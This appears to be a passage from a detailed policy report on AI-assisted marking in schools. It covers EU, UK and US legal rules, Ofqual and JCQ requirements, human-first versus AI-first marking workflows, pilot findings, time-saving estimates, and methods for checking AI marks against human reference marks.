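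A school cannot use a low override rate alone to show that its teachers do not simply follow the tool. If they change two marks in a thousand, they may not be reading the essays, or the tool may be very good. The *SCHUFA* court did not have to decide between these explanations because it accepted the referring court's findings.

Article 22 also applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A homework mark out of 20 probably has no such effect, but a mark that decides a university place does, and the authorities' guidelines give university admissions as an example. Placement decisions based on many small marks, none of which would count as significant by itself, fall in between.

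The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has since rewritten it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful. The main provisions took effect in February 2026.

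The UK's "meaningful" test looks stricter than the EU's "solely" test, but failing it has milder consequences. In the EU, a school that lets the tool decide a significant mark needs one of the three exceptions. Consent is a weak basis because pupils can hardly refuse their school freely. In the UK, the school may generally go ahead if it tells the student about the decision and allows them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as a pupil's health, still face stricter limits. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it.

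So a teacher who approves every significant mark without checking it would probably put her school in breach in most of the EU. In the UK, the school would be in breach only if it failed to provide the safeguards. Schools that sincerely believe a person made the decision are most likely to fail to provide them, because they would see no reason to.

### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

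England has a more direct rule for qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, which does not depend on personal data or on how significant one mark is. Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations, which set and grade qualifications and together issue about 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it wrote to all of them to confirm that using AI as a sole marker of students' work does not comply with its regulations.

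Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons in a policy paper the following April. The first was that marking decisions must use a "human based judgement". The second was precaution, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how AI awards marks could make the system unfair. The first reason follows from the definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Under that definition, the assessor uses criteria to judge the level a learner has reached.

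As AI improves, the case for precaution could weaken, and a system that marks more consistently than the average examiner might eventually remove most of it. The definition would still exclude that system because it is not a person. To allow it, Ofqual would have to change its rules and decide whether the human requirement was only ever a safeguard against errors or had some value of its own.

The rule does not cover all computer-based marking. In its 2024 paper, Ofqual followed the government in describing AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous", and gave computer-based marking with matrices fixed by human experts as an example of a system that is not AI. Automatic scoring of multiple-choice questions can therefore continue. Ofqual was slightly less strict about invigilation, saying that using AI as the sole remote invigilator was "unlikely" to comply.

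*Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper Ofqual published in January 2026, repeats that AI cannot be "the sole mechanism for determining a student's mark" and argues that future policy should consider ethical and social questions as well as technical ones. It is based on discussions with technology experts, awarding organisations and academics. In a blog post about the paper, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but currently "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

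The chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, made the same case to MPs that week. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reported him saying that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, but can detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. In that role AI checks the human marker, which is the reverse of AI-first marking. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reported that Bauckham also thought appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

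Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy paper on 16 July 2026. The new version keeps the five original objectives of fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. The old introduction presented AI as a source of new opportunities and risks for assessment. The new one also mentions efficiency, productivity and growth across the sector, and puts enabling "safe AI driven innovation" first among the paper's aims. The rule on marking did not change. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces a notice in which Ofqual said that its regulatory approach "remains the same".

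Companies that sell assessment technology paid more attention to the change of emphasis. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* describes the update as a welcome sign that the debate has moved on from whether AI has a place in assessment. RM has an interest in that reading because it is adding AI marking to its own platform. But RM also concedes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow.

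### Coursework and the dispute of November 2026

Ofqual regulates awarding organisations, but teachers mark much of the coursework that counts towards qualifications. Their instructions come from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main exam boards. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) lets each school or college decide, after considering data privacy, whether its teachers may use AI to help mark student work. If they use it, a human assessor must still review every piece of work in full, decide its mark regardless of what the tool proposed, and take responsibility for that mark.

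This permission became controversial in November 2026, when Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reported that Dr Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a leading London school, had called it preposterous. Van Reyk argued that no evidence showed general chatbots could mark fairly, that teachers had not been trained to mark with them, and that nothing restricted which tools teachers chose. Van Reyk also pointed out that the Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament she did not believe AI had a place in marking student work. Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), a Hindi account that credits the Mail on Sunday, identifies the school as St Paul's girls' school and notes that it bans AI marking. St Paul's Girls' School's *Generative AI policy* (2026) has a section headed "No use of AI for decision making".

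The permission was already in JCQ's edition of 30 April 2025, although the reports describe the guidance as new. That edition's table of changes lists none to the section on marking, which suggests that the permission is older still. The assessor has to review the whole of every piece of work, which is a stricter requirement than general supervision.

Van Reyk's criticism of the tools is harder to answer. JCQ does not require chatbots to be tested for accuracy before teachers use them, and its marking rule relies entirely on the person to catch errors. Some awarding organisations require more. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* (2026) requires centres (the schools and colleges that run its courses) to train assessors, audit the tool's outputs for errors and bias, and explain how to resolve disagreements between assessor and AI. But documented testing of the tool before use is only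 "best practice".

Replying to the critics, a JCQ spokesperson said that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking, Head Topics reported. JCQ's marking rule does not include the word "primary". A tool could be the primary means without being the sole one, for instance if it proposed every mark and the teacher changed one in 50. If JCQ means to forbid that, it should add "primary" to the rule.

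The coursework at issue may not continue in its present form, though for a different reason. On 18 November, Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) announced that the regulator would soon propose changes to coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications. Ofqual is concerned that nobody can reliably tell whether students wrote the work themselves. The letter does not discuss teachers' use of AI to mark coursework.

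### How much human input stops an AI from being the "sole" marker

On its own, Ofqual's word "sole" would be as easy to satisfy as TeachAI's "not solely", but the definition of an assessor also requires a person to judge the work, which they cannot do without seeing it. JCQ's rule for coursework also specifies how much of the work the person must look at. The rules would apply to different kinds of checking roughly as follows.

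| What the person does | Ofqual: AI must not be the sole marker | JCQ: review all the work and determine the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every proposed mark unread | Breach, on the definition of an assessor | Breach |
| Reads a sample and approves the rest | Probably a breach for the unread work | Breach |
| Reads only the work on which the AI is unsure | Probably a breach for the unread work | Breach |
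| Reads everything with the AI's mark in view | Probably complies | Complies if the person really determines the mark |
| Records a mark before seeing the AI's | Complies | Complies |

The third row matters commercially. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* praises a project in which AI marking agreed with a moderated benchmark more than 91 per cent of the time, across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent responses to people when its confidence was low. This uses examiners efficiently, and an average above 91 per cent may compare well with human markers in some subjects. But the system was the sole marker when its confidence was high. An English awarding organisation could not use this arrangement to decide marks, however accurate it was, unless Ofqual changed its position.

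The association has a reasonable reply, which is that the whole process should be judged on whether it gives accurate marks, and a person reading every script may not be the best way to achieve that. Exam boards already use double marking, moderation and statistical monitoring because individual examiners get tired and drift from the standard. This argument applies to Ofqual's precautionary reason but not to its definition.

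Most teachers will read all the work with the AI's mark in view, and JCQ's wording does not settle whether this is acceptable. The assessor must determine the mark "regardless of the outcomes of an AI tool". This could mean that she must be willing to depart from the tool's mark or, more strictly, that her mark must not depend on the tool at all. A teacher who gives a 12 after seeing an 11, but would have given a 14 after seeing a 15, satisfies only the looser reading. Only marking the work before seeing the AI's mark clearly satisfies the strict reading, and JCQ does not require this.

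NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* requires assessors to review every submission in full and evaluate the AI's output critically. City & Guilds, another awarding organisation, requires the same. Neither sets a minimum review time or says whether the assessor or the AI should mark first. City & Guilds admits that full review "may reduce some of the timesaving benefits".

These rules cover only work that counts towards a qualification. NCFE lets each centre decide how to use AI on formative work, which is marked to guide learning. The teacher has to read all 120 essays if they are A level coursework, but no exam rule prevents her from approving them unread if they are Year 9 homework.

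### State law in the United States

No US federal statute requires a person to review an AI mark. States that have legislated on AI in schools have mostly required districts to have a policy without specifying its contents. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 requiring local school boards and public charter schools to adopt a policy on how students and staff use AI for teaching and assignments. Ohio's 2025 budget act required every district to adopt a policy by 1 July 2026 and the state education department to publish a model policy. A district in either state could comply with a policy that lets teachers approve AI marks unread.

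Other legislatures have put the duty on the state instead of the district. A 2025 Illinois law requires the State Board of Education to produce guidance, which districts don't have to follow. California's legislature ordered a working group to write guidance and a model policy. Washington's "Human-AI-Human" approach is a recommendation, and Idaho's ban on AI grading is in its State Board of Education's guidelines.

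Two states require a human by statute, but only for teaching in community colleges. California requires the instructor of record for a course to be a person. Illinois bars colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction in place of a qualified instructor. These laws have the same limit as England's exam rule, because an instructor who leaves most of the work to software is still the instructor of record.

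Colorado came closest to a general right of human review. Its 2024 AI Act, as passed, covered important decisions about education and gave people a right to appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect.

Texas has no such rule. Since December 2023 it has used an automated engine to score most of the written answers in its state tests, with people rescoring about a quarter of them. If the tests led to a regulated qualification in England and the engine counted as AI, Ofqual would treat it as the sole marker of the answers that people don't rescore.

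### Who enforces the rules, and against whom

Each regime has an enforcer, and all but the American policy laws carry a penalty large enough to worry a school or an exam board. No regulator is known to have punished anyone under these regimes because a teacher approved AI marks without reading the work.

| Regime | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Closest school case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties of deployers | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; each country decides how far it can fine public bodies | None; the duties start in December 2027 |
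| EU GDPR, Article 22 | National data-protection authorities, and courts | €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, with national limits for public bodies | Norway's 2020 notice on International Baccalaureate grades |
| UK rules on automated decisions | The UK's data-protection regulator | £17.5 million or 4 per cent of turnover | Chelmer Valley High School, 2024, over facial recognition |
| England's exam rules | Ofqual for awarding organisations; awarding organisations for schools | 10 per cent of turnover or loss of recognition; suspension from exam work for staff | None known on AI marking |
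| Tennessee and Ohio policy laws | State education authorities | No specific fine | None known |

The Norwegian case is the most similar to marking. The International Baccalaureate cancelled its 2020 exams because of the pandemic and calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and each school's past results. Norway's data-protection authority gave notice that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades, because it considered them unfair and inaccurate. The authority relied on the GDPR's general principles rather than Article 22, so it did not need to decide how much a human had been involved. A student challenging a wrong mark may also find it easier to rely on those principles than on Article 22.

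Data-protection authorities have acted against schools mainly over cameras. Sweden's authority fined a school board 200,000 kronor in 2019 for taking attendance by facial recognition, and ruled that the pupils' consent was invalid because the pupils depended on the school. The UK regulator reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School, in Essex, for introducing facial recognition in its canteen without first assessing the risks. In such cases the regulator can establish that the school used the technology and that the paperwork was missing, but it is much harder to show that a teacher who pressed "approve" had not thought about the mark.

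Ofqual has the same difficulty, and it is also further from the classroom because its sanctions apply to awarding organisations. Schools Week's *Ofqual* reports that the regulator gained a power to "rebuke" boards publicly. A list of announcements in Ofqual's *Schools making strides in cyber security as recovery times improve* includes August 2026 fines of £150,000 for EAL, for "multiple qualification failures", and £25,000 for OTHM, for mishandling malpractice allegations. Neither announcement presents the case as being about AI marking.

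For coursework, Ofqual relies on awarding organisations to check schools, and those organisations rely largely on what schools tell them. NCFE lets centres use AI to help with marking without asking permission, but they must declare it to the external quality assurer who checks their assessment. Moderators then check whether the marks on samples of work meet the national standard, which can expose a tool that marks badly. But if the tool marks well, a teacher who never opened the coursework will pass moderation, even though she has broken JCQ's rule on every piece.

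In the United States, the most relevant precedent is a lawsuit over software that Houston's school district used to rate teachers by their students' test scores. The private company that made the software kept its method secret. The teachers' union claimed that this violated due process because teachers had no way to check whether their ratings were correct, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed the claim to go to trial. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of ratings they could not verify.

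## Choosing where in the process a person decides

England's exam rules set how much of a student's coursework a teacher must read. No such rule exists for homework, set placement and most other school decisions, so each school has to choose who reviews what, and whether they do it before or after the software does. *Making AI work for schools*, from the think tank Brookings, recommends that in all these cases the AI pause until a teacher or administrator has reviewed and explicitly approved its output, whether that is an at-risk flag, a grade or a recommended piece of content. Under this arrangement, a class of 30 students who each do 20 recommended exercises a week would need 600 approvals a week, and most teachers would soon approve them without reading. Review time is better used on decisions where mistakes do the most harm.

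### Sorting decisions by what a mistake costs

A school can find those places by asking how much an error would harm the student, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the student would notice. It might assess four common decisions as follows.

| Decision | Cost of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Would the student notice? | A reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice quiz | A few minutes of misdirected work | Yes, in the next lesson | Often, if the software shows the answers | Software marks; a teacher looks at the class's results |
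| Term grade | A misleading report, perhaps a lower predicted grade | Yes, until other people have relied on it | Only if the grade is far from what she expected | A teacher reads the work and decides the grade first |
| Set placement | Months or years of the wrong teaching | Partly; she will have missed material | Rarely | Staff decide from evidence, with no AI recommendation in view |
| Misconduct finding | A penalty and a damaged reputation | Partly; suspicion can outlast a cleared name | At once | A person investigates and hears the student |

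The three answers sometimes lead to different conclusions. A student wrongly accused of cheating knows it immediately but may be unable to prove that she wrote her own essay. Placement deserves more care than such a routine decision usually gets, because a student in the wrong set may never suspect a mistake.

How a result is used matters more than the type of task. If the head of maths sorts students into sets by their quiz scores, an error in marking a quiz can harm a student as much as an error in placement.

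Some universities already sort tasks this way. *AI for marking*, from Queen Mary University of London, assigns quizzes, numeric problems and coding tests to conventional rule-based software. It allows language models to draft feedback but not to be the final marker of essays. At the London School of Economics, *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) excluded dissertations on taught courses from the first year's pilot.

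In *Formative First* (2026), Jisc, the non-profit body that supports digital technology in UK colleges and universities, recommends using AI first on formative (practice) work because quick comments reach students while they can still use them, whereas the main concern with a final mark is whether it is right. Jisc also warns that formative work is not "no stakes", since misleading feedback can misdirect a student's learning.

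### AI-first marking and the Jisc pilot

Ravindran, in *AI in Assessment*, describes AI-first marking as a common approach among organisations that assess vocational skills, and reports that early pilots cut the time assessors spent drafting feedback. The approach appeals because the teacher always starts with a draft, and the 97th essay gets comments on every criterion even if she is exhausted.

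Jisc's year-long pilot, launched in 2025, provides the most useful account of what happens to human checking. Some participants used Graide, Keath or TeacherMatic, which are built for education, while others built custom assistants in general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. In December, Jisc's *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2025) counted 14 colleges and 21 universities using the three education products, and *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* later put the total at 38 institutions. Jisc imposed few rules, but it required human oversight wherever AI marked or commented on students' work.

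Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes "unintentional steering", in which the AI's feedback influences educators who meant to review it critically. The feedback looks like a complete evaluation, so educators have to separate their own view from the AI's. Experiments on anchoring have measured a similar effect.

The other problem was a drift towards minimal checking, where the educator glances at the work and the feedback and then clicks "next". Jisc first saw this as a lack of diligence, but later saw a reason for it. Participants were using AI to reduce their workload, which assumes that they can trust its output to some extent. If they put significant effort into reviewing everything, it is unclear why they are using AI at all.

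Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) concluded from this that AI marking may not save academics time in the long run. Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI, told the magazine that the gain might instead be richer and more timely feedback for the same effort. That could be worth having, but it would not reduce workload for a school that bought the tool for that purpose.

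Jisc gathered its findings from community sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. The findings show that participants encountered steering and minimal checking, but not how often this happened or how many wrong marks went uncorrected as a result.

In the longer term, teachers may also get worse at giving feedback. Naomi Winstone, an educational psychologist at the University of Surrey, raised this risk in Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI*. If that happens, AI-first marking would slowly weaken the expertise teachers need to review the AI's work.

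### Human-first marking

Jisc's remedy, which it calls dual marking, was to change the order. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing any AI feedback. She then reviews the AI's first draft and gives the platform her notes on both the work and the draft, which it uses to write a second draft. To save time, she concentrates on how well the work succeeds overall and on what stands out, while the AI goes through the criteria and writes up the detail. TeacherMatic's features allow this, and staff can build a custom assistant that works the same way.

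*Feedback with AI*, a guide for university staff, describes a simpler version. The marker jots down phrases such as "weak intro" or "good use of data", pastes them into a chatbot with the task and the criteria, asks for clear feedback of under 200 words, and edits the result. She gets no second opinion, but she also doesn't see an AI judgement that could sway her own.

The teacher's notes prepare her to question the tool's proposed score of 11, and they give the school some evidence that she read the essay, which an approval click does not. But a tired teacher can still write "good, needs more analysis" on every essay, and if the software displays its score as soon as she opens the file, only self-discipline ensures that she writes her notes before looking at it.

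Another gap in Jisc's version is that the teacher writes notes but not necessarily a mark. Suppose the AI scores an essay on five criteria and the mark is the total. A teacher who has written "sharp inference in the middle, thin conclusion" has formed a view of the essay but hasn't decided that it is worth 15, so she may still take the mark from the AI's scores. Where the mark matters, she should write down her own along with her notes.

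Graide keeps the human involved differently. Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* says ten universities were trying it. According to Jisc, the software matches features of a student's work to comments the educator has made on similar work, without using a large language model. It then suggests those comments again and asks her to confirm that they fit. Jisc compares her to a master checking an apprentice. The suggestions at least reflect her own standard, but she still sees them before she has made up her mind. The method also seems likely to struggle with an essay whose argument is unlike any she has marked before.

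None of this took place in schools. The closest participant was Oldham Sixth Form College, whose students are the same age as those in a school's sixth form. Steering and minimal checking should still carry over to schools, because they arise from the order of the work and the reason for buying the tool, neither of which depends on the students' age. Several institutions found that the same piece of work got slightly different output on different runs. Jisc pointed out that human markers vary too and that many institutions have moderation to smooth out the differences, but this reassurance carries over less well to schools, where a set of Year 9 homework essays rarely gets moderated.

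Jisc published a fuller report on 3 November 2026. In it, Jisc found the strongest uses in bounded tasks, such as expanding an educator's notes and structuring feedback, according to Student Voice AI's *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026). Both tasks fit human-first marking, since the educator has to write the notes before the AI can expand them.

### AI as a second marker

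A school can also keep the AI out of the first marking. The teacher marks all 120 essays, the tool marks them separately, and someone rereads any essays where the two marks differ widely. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, suggests this use as a "second pair of eyes", with a human always determining the final mark. It can catch the teacher's mistakes, which checking the AI's marks would not do.

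It saves no marking time, though, so it makes most sense where a school already pays for a second human marker or has no second check at all. The school also has to decide how big a gap between the two marks should trigger a rereading. In ai@cam's *AI in university assessment*, AI marks fell in the same degree band as the human mark in only 35 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the university. If the same were true of school essays, a teacher who reread every essay on which the bands differed would reread between 44 and 78 of the 120. A higher threshold would reduce that number but miss more errors of moderate size, and an essay that teacher and tool both overrate would never be flagged.

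Ideally, a colleague who has seen neither mark should do the rereading. If the teacher rereads her own marking with the AI's mark in front of her, the process reverts to AI-first marking for the essays that are hardest to judge.

### Sending only some of the work to a person

England's exam rules probably prevent an awarding organisation from letting AI mark most of the work and pass only uncertain or borderline cases to a person. A school could still do this for homework, and it would save a lot of time.

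The software chooses which essays the teacher sees, and it can give a wrong mark with high confidence, in which case the essay never reaches her. Selecting borderline cases has a similar flaw. Suppose a grade B starts at 14 and the teacher reads every essay with a proposed mark of 13, 14 or 15. She won't see an essay that deserves 15 but got 11, so the rule catches small errors near the boundary but misses large ones like this. Adding a random sample of the other essays would at least give the school a chance of finding these errors.

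Libnanews' *IA and school correction* (2026) describes a trial in four American university politics courses that relied on students to report marking errors. Teachers marked some examples, and GPT-4 then marked about 88 per cent of 3,080 short answers from 271 students. Students could ask for a person to mark their answer again, but few did. Libnanews points out that this does not mean there were no errors, and a student whose mark is too high has no reason to complain.

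In a separate article for FE News, Ravindran argues that a reviewer at the end of an automated process can create a false sense of assurance. Ravindran says organisations should instead decide how confident the system must be before it acts alone, and how to resolve disagreements between the AI and a person. A school that cannot say how confident the system must be has no basis for letting any essays go without a teacher's review.

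### Evidence without a proposed mark

In all these arrangements except the simplest kind of human-first marking, the AI proposes or calculates a mark at some point. The computer scientist Tim Miller suggested an alternative, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In this approach, the person considers the possible decisions, and the software supplies evidence for and against each without recommending one.

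For an essay, the teacher might ask the tool about the 14 to 16 mark band, which requires sustained analysis. The tool would list the passages that support that description and those that count against it. Because the tool doesn't show her a suggested mark of 11, she is more likely to notice the good inference in the middle paragraph.

The evidence a tool presents can still influence the teacher's judgment. If it lists five weaknesses and one strength, she may count them instead of considering how much each one matters. A language model can misquote an essay or miss its best point, so each item should link to the passage it describes. Weighing evidence also takes longer than editing a proposed mark.

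Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions with it than with an AI's recommendation, though they were slightly more likely to rely too little on the model when it was right. The experiments did not involve teachers marking essays. In schools, the approach may suit decisions about set placement and misconduct better than routine marking, because these decisions are infrequent, have limited options and often rest on mixed evidence.

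### What secondary teachers reported

There is less evidence from school classrooms. In spring 2025, 19 teachers in Washington State tried the grading feature of a platform called Colleague AI, mostly with students aged about 13 to 18. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses 936 pieces of work from 33 classrooms, along with surveys and interviews. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pilot more fully. Staff of the company behind the platform co-wrote both papers.

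Liu and colleagues report that the teachers, who used AI-first marking, often ignored or adjusted the scores, but many treated the comments as a useful first draft. One marine biology teacher had set an assessment worth 10 points, and the tool scored some students out of 20. Other teachers said it took off points for things not in the rubric.

The comments had problems too. Among the 13 teachers who returned a survey, 57 per cent found the feedback clear and actionable, 24 per cent found it vague or unhelpful, and 18 per cent found it incorrect or misleading. A maths teacher told Tian and colleagues that the time saving was great, but only if the comments matched what the teacher would have said: "Otherwise I have to re-do it anyway." The researchers coded what teachers had told them and counted 29 mentions of trouble setting up the features and nine of saving time.

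Students wanted faster grades, but they also wanted their teacher to read their work. An English teacher who usually took two to three weeks to return writing said that students loved the prospect of a quick grade. But when a science teacher asked students whether AI could grade all their work, they all said no, because they wanted the teacher to see their "jokes and emotions". The science teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than the teacher's own.

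The teachers were volunteers, and the researchers did not watch them mark. A score out of 20 on a 10-point assessment is also a very easy error to spot. The teachers' distrust shows that they noticed some mistakes, but nobody checked how many wrong but plausible scores they accepted. The pilot does support treating comments and marks differently, by letting the AI draft comments for the teacher to edit while she decides the mark herself.

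### Where the time saving comes from

The example of the 120 essays shows why it is hard to review essays carefully and still save a lot of time. The figures below are illustrative. They are higher than the five minutes allowed earlier for reading an essay and checking its mark because they cover writing or editing comments as well as deciding the mark.

| How the teacher works | Minutes per essay | Total hours | Hours saved |
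|---|---|---|---|
| Marks without AI | 10 | 20 | None |
| AI-first, rereading every essay in full | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Human-first, with AI writing up her notes | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| AI-first, skimming | 1 | 2 | 18 |

Human-first marking is faster than careful AI-first marking here on the assumption that the teacher can edit comments built from her own notes more quickly than she can check a full set she had no part in. That assumption could easily be wrong. If comparing marks and rereading the disputed essays added an average of two minutes per essay, human-first marking would take 18 hours and be the slower of the two.

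The gap between either careful method and skimming is much harder to close. Skimming saves 18 hours, and the better careful method saves six. The other 12 hours, two-thirds of what skimming saves, come from not reading the work properly.

Even if a better tool wrote comments that needed no editing, the teacher would still need her ten hours to read the essays. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) gives a similar example from higher education, in which an instructor marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each, for a total of 75,000 words to read and 10,000 to write. Writing is slower, as Copeland notes, but it is the only part the AI can take over if the instructor still reads every essay.

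Setting up the tool also takes time. Jisc's participants mentioned the effort of setup, training and getting used to new platforms. If our teacher spent four hours learning the tool and rewriting her rubric for it, careful AI-first marking would save her no time on the first set of essays, though she might make up the hours on later ones.

Surveys also suggest that AI saves less time than the enthusiasm for it implies. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reports that half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours, and one in ten said it had added to their work. Those answers cover all uses of AI, not only marking. Over 60 per cent of awarding organisations make AI-assisted marking a priority for future investment, according to FE News' *Digital Assessment*. Yet the bodies behind that research say future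 work still needs to examine where AI increases efficiency once human review is counted.

A school leader who introduces a marking tool should therefore expect to save closer to six hours than to 18. If the school needs to save the other 12 hours, it could set fewer essays, or return some with AI comments and no mark and tell students that no teacher has read those essays.

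## Checking the AI's marks against human marks

A teacher who reviews AI marks needs to know what kind of mistake to expect. If she knows that the tool tends to give strong essays a middling mark, she has a reason to look again at a thoughtful essay with a proposed 11. A teacher who knows nothing about the tool's errors lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. She has no reason to doubt any of the 120 marks more than the others, and in practice she may not question any of them.

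Suppliers publish accuracy figures, but these come from other students' work, and research from 2026 suggests that they transfer badly between settings. A school has to compare a tool's marks with its teachers' marks to find out where the tool makes mistakes with the school's own students.

### Building a reference set

For this the school needs a reference set, meaning pieces of student work with agreed human marks. The procedure is simple, though not quick:

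1. Choose about 50 past essays on the kind of task the tool will mark, remove the names, and make sure there are enough very strong and very weak ones.
2. Have two teachers mark every essay separately, without seeing each other's marks or the AI's. Record how often they agree, then let them settle their differences.
3. Run the tool on the same essays, with the rubric and instructions that teachers will actually use.
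4. Compare the AI's marks with the agreed marks, both overall and grade by grade.
5. Repeat the comparison on a fixed schedule, such as once a term, and every time the supplier changes the model.

If the school rewrites its instructions until the AI's marks match the human marks on these 50 essays, it has to test the final version on different essays. This procedure tests the AI but not the people who review its marks. To test them, a school would have to plant wrong marks for them to find.

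Marking 50 essays twice at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, before any discussion. That is more than the four to six hours that careful review might save on one set of 120 essays, so the check saves time overall only if the school uses the tool repeatedly. Later checks take much less time because the human marks already exist.

### What the agreement figures show and hide

Suppose a school grades its 50 essays from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). The rows below show the grade the two teachers agreed on, and the columns show the AI's grade.

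| Human grade | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 | AI gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 12 | 30 | 8 | 50 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same grade from the AI and the human marker. Here it is 8 + 18 + 6 = 32 out of 50, or 64 per cent.

Severity is how far a marker's average is below or above the agreed marks. The AI gave an average grade of 1.92 and the teachers gave 2.04, so the AI was harsher by 0.12 of a grade.

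Quadratic weighted kappa, a standard statistic in research on automated marking, penalises large disagreements more than small ones and allows for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = 1 − Σ(w × O) ÷ Σ(w × E)

The sums run over all nine combinations of human and AI grade. For each combination, O is the number of essays and E is the number expected by chance, given each marker's total for each grade. E equals the row total times the column total, divided by 50. The weight w is the squared distance between the two grades, so it is 0 if they match, 1 if they are one grade apart and 4 if they are two apart.

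In this example, the two marks differ by one grade on 18 essays and by two grades on none, so the first sum is 18. The second sum is 46.32. Kappa is 1 − 18 ÷ 46.32, or about 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

None of these three figures shows that the tool marked down 8 of the 14 top essays. The severity figure looks harmless because the tool also overrates weak essays, which partly offsets its underrating of strong ones. Someone has to read the bottom row of grades to see the problem.

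Suppliers sometimes report a looser measure, which is how often the AI comes within one point of the official score. According to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), CoGrader's marking tool did so on 98.3 per cent of 1,764 answers from the Texas state tests. In the example above, the AI comes within one grade on all 50 essays, but a tool that gave every essay a 2 would do the same and have a kappa of zero.

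The teacher can also use the table to decide which essays to recheck. When she reviews new essays she sees only the AI's grade, so she needs to read the table by column. The AI proposed a 2 for 30 essays, and 12 of those grades are wrong, including those of all eight underrated top essays. If she rechecked only the essays with a proposed 3, she would find two errors and none of the underrated essays.

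But the sample has only fourteen top essays, so the true share of top essays that the tool marks down could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. The school should add more strong essays before relying on the figure.

### Equal correlation, unequal marks

Researchers often judge a marking tool by its correlation with human marks, which measures whether the two sets of marks rise and fall together. If the tool gave every essay five marks fewer than a human did, its marks would still correlate perfectly with the human's.

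*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports an audit, dated August 2026, in which 12 language models each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on the 0–1,000 scale of the country's national secondary-school exam. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and versions of Amazon's Nova, Meta's Llama and Qwen. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. But the most generous model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. On an essay marked out of 20, that is more than four marks.

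Trained people can be much closer to each other than this. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained raters had marked. The raters' averages differed by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15 to 33 per cent of it.

Model updates also changed the marks. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, or 13 per cent of the scale, while a new version of Amazon's Nova Lite raised it by 125. A school that compared autumn marks from one version with spring marks from the next could mistake the update for a large fall or rise in the quality of pupils' writing. Suppliers can also change or withdraw a model without much notice, and one of the 12 became unavailable during the study.

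Such a shift is fairly easy to detect. Sunkavalli found that marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually reveal four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. This comparison requires no new human marking, but the school must have kept the old version's marks.

Correcting the marks is harder. The obvious method is to calculate the model's average error on a reference set and add it to every new mark. Without correction, the models' typical error (the root mean square) was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 reference essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Using 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error this method can remove, but most of the total error remained because it varied from essay to essay.

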